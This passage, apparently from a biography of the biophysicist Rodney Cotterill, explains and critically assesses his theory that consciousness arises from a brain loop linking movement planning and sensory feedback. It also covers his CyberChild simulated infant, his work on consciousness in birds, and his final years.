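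His main example was the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims by turning a flagellum that works like a ship's propeller. Turning it one way drives the cell forward, and reversing it makes the cell tumble and set off in a new direction. The cell keeps going while it absorbs enough food and tumbles when the supply drops. Cotterill said that the bacterium has no senses and finds food only by bumping into it.

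This is wrong about the senses. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* has receptors for particular chemicals and swims towards some that it cannot use as food. Still, the cell has to swim to find out which way the concentration rises, because it compares the present level with the level a few seconds earlier. The example therefore supports a weaker claim, that the bacterium both probes and responds.

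Cotterill also cited an experiment in which honeybees flew through a short patterned tube to reach nectar about a metre away. Back at the hive, their dances signalled a distance of tens of metres. The bees had measured distance by how much the scene changed as they flew, which is sensory feedback from their own movement.

Cotterill thought people learn about the world by moving and sensing the feedback. For example, the eyes scan a page, a blind reader's fingertips move across Braille, and a listener silently mimics the speaker's words. In his view, thinking is the brain's simulation of movements and the feedback they would bring, carried out while the muscles stay still.

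### The circuit

An animal that explores by moving must distinguish the sensations it causes from those it does not. For example, it must be able to tell touching something from being touched. Cotterill thought the brain does this with a loop of connections.

Signals from the senses reach the back of the cortex, which separates them into features. The signals then travel forward and converge on what Cotterill called the muscle-directing region, meaning the premotor and supplementary motor areas. This region plans movements, while the primary motor cortex activates the muscles. A muscle can be in only one state at a time, so the region has to prevent plans from conflicting. He believed that experience is unified because only one course of action can pass through this bottleneck.

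The region that directs the muscles also sends out an efference copy, an internal copy of the movement command. The copy travels back to the sensory cortex, partly through structures beneath the cortex, and lets the brain predict how the movement should feel. Someone walking on level ground hardly notices their steps. If a foot lands in a hole, the sensation does not match the prediction, and the step becomes the focus of attention.

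On the way back, signals pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. A layer of cells there, the nucleus reticularis, acts as a gate that lets some signals through to the cortex and blocks others. Cotterill proposed that the anterior cingulate, an area that also receives pain signals, controls this gate. He found the arrangement unsurprising, since pain is always a possible result of exploring. In *A loopy model of mind* (2000), a review of the book in Times Higher Education, the engineer Igor Aleksander picked out another role that Cotterill gave the anterior cingulate, a "veto-on-the-fly" that can stop an action before it happens.

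The basal ganglia, a group of structures below the cortex, supply the drive to act. Cotterill compared them to a car's clutch. He likened the jerky first movements of a patient with Parkinson's disease to those of a car driven by a learner. The basal ganglia's main input area, the striatum, contains two interwoven tissues, the matrix and the striosomes. He suspected that one handles actual movements and the other imagined ones, which would explain how a person can drive while thinking about something else. The cerebellum learns which sensations routinely follow which movements, so that the brain can predict and ignore those sensations. The prefrontal cortex holds several possible actions in working memory while the brain compares them.

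The anatomy is largely uncontroversial, but the evidence that this loop produces consciousness is weaker. Cotterill relied on a 1996 brain-scanning study that found activity in parts of the loop when people paid attention. But the volunteers were doing a reaction-time task, so they were preparing to move, and motor areas would probably have been active even if attention doesn't depend on them. The scans also averaged activity over about a minute, which is far too long to show signals going round a loop.

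### Schemata, sensations and new reflexes

Cotterill used the term schema (plural schemata) for a stored link between a pattern of movement commands and the feedback it brings. By his count, *E. coli* has two, swimming on and tumbling. A person has a great many and can combine them into larger ones. A child learning to walk or read must attend to every step or letter. With practice these become automatic, and the child can attend to the journey or the sentence instead.

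Cotterill suspected that the brain stores new schemata during dreams. An infant who bites its own finger learns what happens, and can later apply the lesson without thought while eating. His idea would fit the large amount of time infants spend in dreaming sleep. Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison had proposed the opposite, that dreams remove unwanted memories. Cotterill doubted that a brain so prone to storing things by mistake would have survived evolution.

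Cotterill also used schemata to explain raw sensations, which philosophers call qualia. The painfulness of pain, as distinct from the damage to the body, is a quale. He proposed that a quale arises when attention accompanies a schema. Raw sensation marks an event as caused or not caused by the animal, and shows what the event means for its body.

This gives sensations a use, but it does not explain why marking a signal should feel like anything. Cotterill noted that the brain uses efference copies unconsciously to correct for the motion of the eyes and head. He answered with a story about a biographer of Mark Twain who keeps coming across a man named Samuel Clemens, always in the same places as Twain, and finally realises that the two are one person. In the same way, he said, the sensations that let an animal tell the two kinds of input apart simply are consciousness. But the biographer has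 records of both names to compare. To support his claim about consciousness, Cotterill needed to show that experience occurs wherever the brain does this kind of marking, and his evidence did not show this.

On the question of why consciousness evolved, Cotterill argued that it lets an animal acquire new context-specific reflexes during its own life. These are automatic responses suited to particular circumstances. In his view, an unconscious animal might behave in very intricate ways, but it would never add to its repertoire.

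Bees are a problem for this claim. Cotterill regarded them as unthinking automatons, although he knew that they learn to associate signals with rewards. In 2017 researchers in London trained bumblebees to roll a small ball to a target for sugar, a skill they are not born with. He also suggested that play is the best outward sign of consciousness, because an animal that can learn new tricks gains from experimenting. In *Do Bumble Bees Play?* (2022), Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues reported that bees rolled balls repeatedly with no reward. Bees therefore pass Cotterill's behavioural test but lack the circuit he thought necessary, so at least one of these criteria must be a poor guide to consciousness.

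### Six Fs and half a second

Cotterill used a reading test to argue that attention involves the muscles. He asked people to count the Fs while reading aloud a sentence that begins "Finished files are the result of months of scientific study" and ends with "the wisdom of years". The sentence has six Fs, but most people he tested found three, as he did himself, because they missed the F in each "of".

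He first gave readers a sentence about gnus that contains six Ns, and expected most people to find nearly all of them, including those in "no", "in" and "on". So short words alone could not explain why people miss the Fs. He attributed this to pronunciation, because the F in "of" sounds like a V, which the mouth forms differently. If readers look for a letter by preparing to say it, they will miss one that has the wrong sound.

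Pronunciation may well be part of the answer, but psychologists had already found another part. Drewnowski and Healy (1977), in *Detection Errors on The and And*, asked people to mark letters in short passages and found that they made unusually many errors on "the" and "and", even though every letter in "and" has its ordinary sound. Readers seem to take in very common words as wholes, and "of" is one of the most common words in English. People made fewer errors when the words appeared in a list or in the wrong grammatical place, which pronunciation would not explain.

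The instructions are also a problem, because Cotterill had people read aloud, which uses the speech muscles whether or not attention requires it. Even in silent reading, a reader might imagine the sound of a letter without preparing to say it. The test shows that people do not search text purely by the shape of the letters, but not that they must use the muscle-directing region to be conscious of a letter.

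His other evidence came from Benjamin Libet, who studied patients who were awake during brain surgery. A tap on the hand sends a signal to the cortex in about 40 milliseconds. But when Libet's team stimulated the cortex directly, they had to continue for at least 350 milliseconds before the patient felt anything. Libet concluded from these and other results that awareness of a tap takes about half a second to develop. A signal can cross the whole brain in about 100 milliseconds, so Cotterill asked what happened to it in the remaining time. He thought it was going round the loop while the brain recalled memories and settled on a schema.

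He connected this delay with the psychologist Max Velmans's example sentence about a state park, which begins "The forest ranger did not permit us" and ends "without a permit". Readers stress the two "permits" differently without thinking about it, which Velmans took as a sign that the processing is unconscious. Cotterill replied that readers need the context and have time to build it. A speech sound takes at least 50 milliseconds to say, and about nineteen come before the first "permit", so nearly a second has passed by then.

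Libet's half-second delay is not well enough established to support this argument. His patients tended to feel a tap on the hand before a cortical stimulus that had started slightly earlier. Libet proposed that the brain dates the tap back to when its signal arrived. A simpler possibility is that people feel a real tap quickly, and only the artificial stimulus takes half a second to work. He also found that stimulating the cortex shortly after a tap could prevent the patient from reporting it, but the stimulation may have erased the memory of the tap rather than prevented the experience. Even a real delay would not show that signals were circulating through motor areas, because they might instead be circulating within the sensory cortex or slowly building up to a threshold in one place.

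### Intelligence, creativity and autism

Cotterill defined intelligence as the ability to link simple movements, real or imagined, into more complex ones. Language requires this as much as dancing does, since a speaker must string together movements of the tongue, lips and jaw. He therefore predicted that children who have trouble with language would often have trouble with flowing movement too.

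*Autism, Intelligence and Consciousness* (1994) brought autism into the theory, nine years after Cotterill's paper on fever in autistic people. In 1998 Philip Teitelbaum and colleagues published a study that seemed to confirm the connection, based on home videos of infants who were later diagnosed with autism. A typical infant learns to roll over by turning the head, then the shoulders and then the hips. Cotterill reported that the infants in the videos had great difficulty with such sequences, long before anyone could have tested their speech.

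The finding has not held up well. Ozonoff and colleagues (2008), in *Gross Motor Development, Movement Abnormalities, and Early Identification of Autism*, also used home videos but added a group of children with other developmental delays. Only that group showed more abnormal movements than typical children; the autistic groups did not. Some of the autistic children reached motor milestones late, but so did the children with other delays. Movement problems are common in autism, but these results give little reason to think that such problems cause the difficulties with language.

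In this theory, creativity is the discovery of new links between movements. Cotterill imagined candidate schemata racing each other towards a threshold, and then asked where new candidates come from, since competition among existing ones would produce nothing new. He suggested that they come from the connections that run backwards from later sensory areas to earlier ones, which he and Nielsen had modelled in their work on 40 Hz rhythms. These spread more widely than the forward connections, so they might pick up correlations that the person was not looking for. That could explain why people often do not know where their good ideas came from, but Cotterill offered no experiment to test this suggestion.

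### The critics

Reviewers generally admired the scope of *Enchanted Looms* but were less sure of its theory. Aleksander, in Times Higher Education, liked Cotterill's engineering approach to how complex loops stay stable. He also noted that the model would be hard to test, because a test must compare brain measurements with people's reports of what they feel. In his review, *Consciousness in the loops* (2000), Jon Opie pointed out that researchers disagree even about what a theory of consciousness should explain.

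Amini thought the book said too little about how the brain forms concepts. Cotterill described the brain as abstracting the general from the particular, but Jerry Fodor had argued that a learner must already have a concept to notice what its examples share. Amini also doubted the book's evolutionary account. Natural selection favours a trait only if individuals or families that have it leave more offspring, and nobody had shown this for cognition, which might be a by-product of larger brains. This demand for evidence is fair, though it applies to most accounts of why minds evolved.

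In 2000, the journal *Brain and Mind* printed two more hostile reviews, by the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne. Cotterill introduced them in *On Brain and Mind* (2000). Prinz argued that consciousness needs intermediate-level sensory processing, attention and working memory, and that all of these can be separated from the systems for action. He suggested that consciousness might be an advance on an earlier stage of evolution, when sensation and movement were more closely linked.

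Paralysis is the obvious test of the theory, since paralysed people remain conscious. *Movement, Acquisition of Novel Context-Specific Reflexes and Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Cotterill, 2000) is a reply to Prinz, and eight of the thirteen works it cites concern motor neurone disease. Because Cotterill distinguished planning a movement from activating it, he could answer that a patient who cannot move may still be able to plan movements. But the disease often spreads into frontal areas beyond the primary motor cortex, and patients remain conscious then too. Only a patient who remained conscious after losing the whole muscle-directing region would refute him, and such damage is rare.

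Prinz later took a milder view. In *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, he listed Cotterill among the theorists who tie consciousness to the body, and allowed that some aspects of experience may depend on systems that sense and control the body. He also cited the hallucinations of people in sensory deprivation tanks as evidence against theories that make the outside world part of experience. This objection does not apply to Cotterill's theory, because his internal loop can run without input from the surroundings.

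Kinsbourne rejected the idea of a core circuit. He held that the contents of consciousness are the momentary activity of the whole cortex, with every part contributing to some degree and one pattern dominant at a time. Since consciousness is that activity, he said, it can give an animal no advantage beyond what the network already gives. Cotterill's *Muscular hyperspace and navigation in the theatre that never closes* (2000), published in the same volume, was probably a reply to Kinsbourne. The two men's views on whether consciousness gives an advantage were closer than they seemed. If sensations simply are the brain's way of marking its own actions, as Cotterill's Twain story implies, then the benefit comes from the marking and consciousness adds nothing further. They still disagreed about which parts of the brain matter most.

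Cotterill disagreed with Germund Hesslow, a Swedish neuroscientist who in 1994 had also described thought as simulated action. As Cotterill understood Hesslow's theory, animals first had a route from stimulus to response and then learned to run it internally. Cotterill objected that this left out the animal's internal drive and allowed speech to have existed before consciousness, which he thought bizarre. He thought evolution had to form new connections between existing parts of the brain before animals could learn and use new schemata, including speech. The two theories make similar predictions about a living brain, so it will be hard to tell from brain scans which is right.

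### Simulated action in a robot

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, found the idea of thought as simulation useful but incomplete. In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, Shanahan (2006) argued that the idea can explain what conscious thoughts are about but not why some brain activity is conscious and some is not. Cotterill's explanation for that difference was attention, but Shanahan preferred Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes compete and the winner's information becomes conscious by being broadcast to all the others.

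Shanahan combined the two ideas in a controller for a simulated wheeled robot, built from almost 40,000 artificial neurons and over three million connections. In one run the robot faced a green cylinder, with a red one out of view to the right and a blue one out of view to the left. It initially tended to turn right. A model of the basal ganglia held that action back while an internal loop called up the expected result, the red cylinder. He had trained the system to treat red as a punishment, so the tendency to turn right weakened. The loop then tried turning left, called up the blue cylinder and triggered a reward signal, and the robot turned left. The process took 23 cycles, or about 17 seconds.

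The run shows that a machine can use Cotterill's kind of loop to look ahead before it acts. It is weaker evidence about the brain, because Shanahan had already trained the system on all the associations it needed, including which action leads to which cylinder. He put words such as "conscious" in quotation marks when he applied them to the robot, because it could do so little and its world was so bare.

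### Frontal and motor areas since Cotterill

Researchers have since argued about whether experience depends on the front of the brain or the back. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front*, reviewed the evidence from patients and brain scans. Damage to the prefrontal cortex can change personality and planning, but surveys of such injuries have not found that it takes away visual experience. Matthias Michel, who defends a prefrontal role, replied that this does not rule one out, and that prefrontal activity is not simply a result of asking people to report what they see. Injuries seldom destroy the whole prefrontal cortex on both sides, so the surviving tissue may be enough to support visual experience.

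Cotterill's theory depends on the motor-planning areas just behind the prefrontal cortex. In 1848 an iron rod badly damaged the prefrontal cortex of Phineas Gage, a railway worker. Cotterill noted that the rod had spared the motor-planning areas and that Gage remained conscious. This fits the theory but does not test it, and surgical cases come closer to a test. Patients who lose the supplementary motor area on one side sometimes cannot speak or start a movement for days or weeks, yet they stay awake and can often follow what people say to them. These cases count against the theory but do not refute it, because the supplementary motor area on the other side and the premotor areas still work.

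In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of rival theories, published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The group recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters, many of which required no response. Areas at the back of the brain carried information about what people saw and stayed active as long as the image lasted. Frontal areas carried some of the same information but lacked certain details, and they generally did not respond when the image disappeared, although the workspace theory had predicted that they would. If frontal activity were needed throughout an experience, it should probably have lasted longer. But the study was not designed to test Cotterill's theory, and it measured brain activity without interfering with it.

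Cotterill's emphasis on structures beneath the cortex seems more plausible now. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, found that activity in the cortex, the structures below it and the cerebellum all correlates with consciousness. Cotterill's circuit includes so much of the brain that such a general result was likely to agree with it. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, reported a more specific result. They recorded from electrodes in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex of patients who reported whether they had seen a faint image. When the patients saw it, certain thalamic nuclei became active early and drove brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex. This supports a thalamic gate of some kind, though the nuclei were not the one Cotterill chose, and the loop ran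 to the prefrontal cortex rather than to his muscle-directing region.

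## CyberChild, bird consciousness and the last years (1998 to 2007)

Cotterill considered conscious computers a serious possibility, as the subtitle of *Enchanted Looms*, "Conscious Networks in Brains and Computers", suggests. His theory ties consciousness to a pattern of connections, so it does not limit consciousness to living tissue. A computer running the right circuit would be a candidate if it had a body to move and received feedback from moving it. Five years after the book, he described his attempt to build such a system.

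### A simulated infant

In *CyberChild*, Cotterill (2003) simulated the nervous system and body of a very young infant to search for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies conscious experience. The simulated infant had only two senses, hearing and touch. Its muscles controlled its voice, feeding and bladder, functions Cotterill chose because they matter most at the start of life. This limited design meant he did not have to model sight, speech or walking.

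Each unit in the network represented a group of neurons and was either on or off. In a review of research on machine consciousness, Gamez (2008) reported that each brain area had twenty units, about half of which were on at any moment. The areas included the premotor and supplementary motor cortex, parts of the thalamus, the hippocampus (important for memory) and the amygdala (important for emotion). They also included the frontal eye fields, even though the infant could not see.

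If exactly ten of its twenty units are on, an area can have 184,756 different patterns, which is very few for a piece of brain containing millions of neurons. Even fifty such areas would need only 1,000 units, a small fraction of the number in Shanahan's robot controller. CyberChild was realistic in the connections between its areas, which Cotterill copied from known anatomy. They included the efference-copy connections central to his theory.

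The simulated body had a stomach, a bladder and a blood glucose level that fell as the infant used energy. It also had muscle spindles, sensors that signal how far a muscle is stretched, so the network received feedback from its own movements. Pain receptors responded to a full bladder and to an unchanged nappy. They responded to hunger only when stomach milk and blood glucose were both low.

In this example of a possible feeding cycle, the numbers are illustrative and not taken from Cotterill. The infant's stomach and bladder are empty, its glucose stands at 60, and it burns 2 units a minute. Hunger pain starts when the stomach is empty and glucose drops below 30, so the pain receptors do not fire for the first fifteen minutes. Then they fire, the network drives the voice muscles, and the infant cries. An efference copy of the command goes to the hearing area, which could help the network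 distinguish its own cry from other sounds. A human operator now has fifteen minutes to act before glucose reaches zero, when the infant counts as dead.

Suppose the operator supplies a bottle after five minutes, when glucose is down to 20. The infant raises the bottle to its mouth and drinks 40 units of milk. The hunger pain stops immediately because the stomach is no longer empty, although blood sugar stays low for another ten minutes. If the infant digests one unit of milk a minute and gets 3 units of glucose from it, glucose rises by a net 1 unit a minute and returns to 60 after forty minutes. If each unit of milk also produces half a unit of urine, a bladder that holds 20 units fills just as the stomach empties, which can also make the infant cry.

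The operator then had to work out whether the infant needed milk or a clean nappy. CyberChild could hold its bottle and tense its bladder muscle, but Gamez stressed that it could not survive unless it communicated its state to the operator.

### Would passing the test show consciousness?

Cotterill planned to look for consciousness in CyberChild's behaviour and in its ability to acquire new reflexes during its simulated life. In his theory, this ability made consciousness useful to animals. As one sign, he hoped to see the infant change how it communicated with the operator. For example, an operator might bring milk only after one long cry, and change the nappy only after two short ones. An infant that learned to give the right cry for each need would have acquired two context-specific reflexes.

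Such a result would show that the network could learn. To conclude that it was conscious, one would already have to accept Cotterill's theory, so the result could not be evidence for the theory. Much simpler systems, which few people would call conscious, can also learn new responses. Experimenters have cut the spinal cords of rats and found that the cord below the cut, with no connection to the brain, can still learn to keep a leg raised when lowering it brings a shock.

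If communication improved, it might also be because the human operator had become better at guessing what the cries meant, as parents do. Replacing the operator with a program that responded to cries by fixed rules would rule this out.

Cotterill could also have compared CyberChild with a version that lacked the efference-copy connections. If only the complete version had learned new reflexes, the result would have supported his claim that animals need the loop for this kind of learning, but it would not have shown whether either version had any experiences.

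Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, suggest a more demanding standard than acquiring a reflex. One of their six indicators is goal-directed behaviour, which depends on whether an action still produces its result. The operator could test CyberChild for this by delivering milk on a schedule, whether or not the infant cried. A goal-directed infant should then cry less for milk, while one with a fixed habit would keep crying. Pennartz and colleagues treat no single indicator as decisive, and they prefer long observation of a machine to a brief test like Alan Turing's. Cotterill's plan to follow CyberChild through a simulated life fits that advice.

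In 2025 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed checking AI systems against a list of indicators drawn from several theories of consciousness. Two of these indicators, learning from feedback to pursue goals and modelling how one's outputs change one's inputs, are close to Cotterill's ideas. A working CyberChild might have met both. But the list also includes indicators from rival theories, such as a global workspace, and meeting some indicators makes a system a stronger candidate for consciousness without proving that it is conscious.

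### What became of CyberChild

In 2003 Cotterill described the project as still in its very early stages. He had seen no sign of consciousness in the simulation but knew of no fundamental reason why it could not eventually develop and be observed there. *Machine Consciousness*, a Metapsychology review of the collection that contained his paper, called this conclusion "disappointingly weak" and noted that the new reflexes had apparently not appeared either. The reviewer was also disappointed by the collection's other engineering projects.

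Gamez, who was developing a neural network for a humanoid robot called CRONOS, mostly classified CyberChild instead of judging whether it would work. In his doctoral thesis, Gamez (2008) distinguished machines that behave like conscious people, machines that have features such as imagination or emotion, machines built on an architecture linked to consciousness, and machines that have experiences. He thought CyberChild belonged mainly with those built on such an architecture. Cotterill hoped to use its behaviour to identify the neural correlates of consciousness, and perhaps to create experience.

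Gamez warned that simulating fear may be very different from producing it, just as a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold. The same doubt applies to CyberChild's pain, which was a signal that switched on when certain quantities crossed a threshold. But Gamez was close to Cotterill on whether computers could be conscious in principle. He argued that brains and computers are both physical systems, and that nobody knows enough about how brains produce consciousness to rule it out in computers.

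Cotterill told Gamez in December 2006 that he was working on CyberChild's hippocampus. This part was probably essential, because any test of new reflexes would need a working memory system. In March 2007, Arrabales knew of no official website for the project (*Rodney Cotterill’s CyberChild*, 2007). Cotterill died that summer, and Gamez thought it unlikely that anyone would continue the work. There are no known published results after 2003 and no known direct successor.

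A simpler robot experiment did produce results. One of the researchers was Hesslow, whose theory of thought as simulated action Cotterill had criticised. As Gamez described it, Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow gave a simulated wheeled robot one network that turned sensory input into movement and another that predicted the next sensory input. In 2005 they reported that when they replaced the robot's sensory input with its own predictions, it behaved much as before, although the activity inside the network was very different. The robot had far less simulated anatomy than CyberChild, which makes it harder to argue that internal simulation needs Cotterill's full circuit, but the experiment did not address consciousness.

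### Circuits in birds and mammals

Cotterill also looked for his circuit in other animals. Birds were a good choice because some make tools or learn long sequences of song, yet they lack the layered cortex of mammals. The pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, forms the cortex in mammals, but in birds it consists mostly of clusters of cells.

In a 2005 paper, the neuroanatomist Ann Butler and three colleagues compared bird brains with several theories of consciousness, including Cotterill's. *Bird brains* (2007), a blog post about the paper, praised its account of bird anatomy but not the theories. The blogger complained that the theories contradicted each other and that their proponents found in the brain whatever their hypotheses required. The second complaint is reasonable in Cotterill's case because his proposed circuit is so broad.

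In *Mammalian and Avian Neuroanatomy and the Question of Consciousness in Birds* (2006), Butler and Cotterill compared the circuits that connect the thalamus with the pallium in mammals and birds. They found the circuits very similar, although the cells are arranged differently. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* cites the paper for the proposal that two parts of the bird pallium, the Wulst and the dorsal ventricular ridge, correspond to the sensory cortex of mammals. Both parts receive sensory signals from the thalamus.

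Butler and Cotterill concluded that complex cognition, and the higher-level consciousness they associated with it, may depend on the pattern of the circuits rather than on layers. They found the corresponding circuits much less developed in reptiles, with some parts missing. Amphibians lack the main pathways that carry sensory signals through the thalamus to the pallium. Butler and Cotterill therefore thought that both groups had less potential for higher-level consciousness than birds and mammals. Their argument assumes that these circuits produce consciousness in mammals. If so, birds are good candidates for consciousness, but finding the same circuits in birds does not confirm the assumption.

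In 2020 Andreas Nieder and two colleagues at Tübingen reported an experiment on two carrion crows. A faint light appeared on some trials, and after a delay the crow saw a coloured cue. With one colour it had to respond if it had seen the light, and with the other if it had not, so it could not know during the delay which response to make. When the light was so faint that the crow sometimes missed it, the activity of cells in the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area that resembles the mammalian prefrontal cortex, predicted what the crow would report.

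Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, took this as evidence that brains unlike those of mammals can perform the computations needed for consciousness. Nieder, in *Consciousness without cortex*, likewise argued that consciousness does not require a layered cortex. Both agree with Butler and Cotterill on the anatomy. The experiment supports Cotterill's own theory less directly, because it separated what the crow saw from the movement it was about to make. He could have replied that the crow was holding two possible movements in mind, one for each colour, but the recordings did not test for a loop through the motor-planning areas.

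Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, rejected the inference from these recordings to consciousness. He argued that a crow might detect a light and decide how to respond without feeling anything, and that its brain activity would still predict its choice. All animals make choices on uncertain evidence, so the inference he rejected would count them all as conscious. He listed Butler and Cotterill's paper among several examples of confusing cognition with experience.

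Gutfreund is right that the recordings cannot exclude a crow that sees without experiencing anything. But many researchers do not accept his view that no experiment could ever settle the matter. In 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers declared that there was strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) were more cautious in *Conscious birds*, finding growing evidence for sensory awareness and self-awareness in birds, but not enough for a strong conclusion. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, an overview of the same research, adds that the bird data so far fit all three theories the two reviewers considered. The data therefore give little reason to prefer one account of the brain's circuits to another.

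### Teaching, honours and death

Cotterill continued to teach physics and biology together. His textbook *Biophysics: An Introduction* (Wiley, 2002) starts with chemical bonds and goes on to proteins, membranes and nerve signals, subjects he had worked on himself. Its last chapters cover memory and the control of movement. His courses at DTU on biophysics and the physics of the brain were popular, and in 2001 he won a student-nominated Lecturer of the Year award.

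Denmark had made him a Knight, First Class, of the Order of the Dannebrog in 1994. He had also served on the governing bodies of the two Danish academies he belonged to, the Academy of Technical Sciences from 1985 to 1987 and the Royal Danish Academy from 1990 to 1996.

By March 2007 he was an emeritus professor, according to *Rodney M J Cotterill* (Arrabales Moreno, 2007). That year he published *An Inside-Out Paradigm for Consciousness and Intelligence*, whose title probably refers to his long-held view that consciousness begins with an animal's own movements.

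Cotterill died on 24 June 2007, aged 73. On 3 July the local newspaper FuresøAvis printed an obituary by Henrik Bohr, Claus Nielsen and Bjørn Nielsen. Bohr had worked with Cotterill on proteins, and Claus Nielsen had worked with him on rhythms in the cortex. The obituary's title, "En idérig, original forsker", means "An original researcher, full of ideas".
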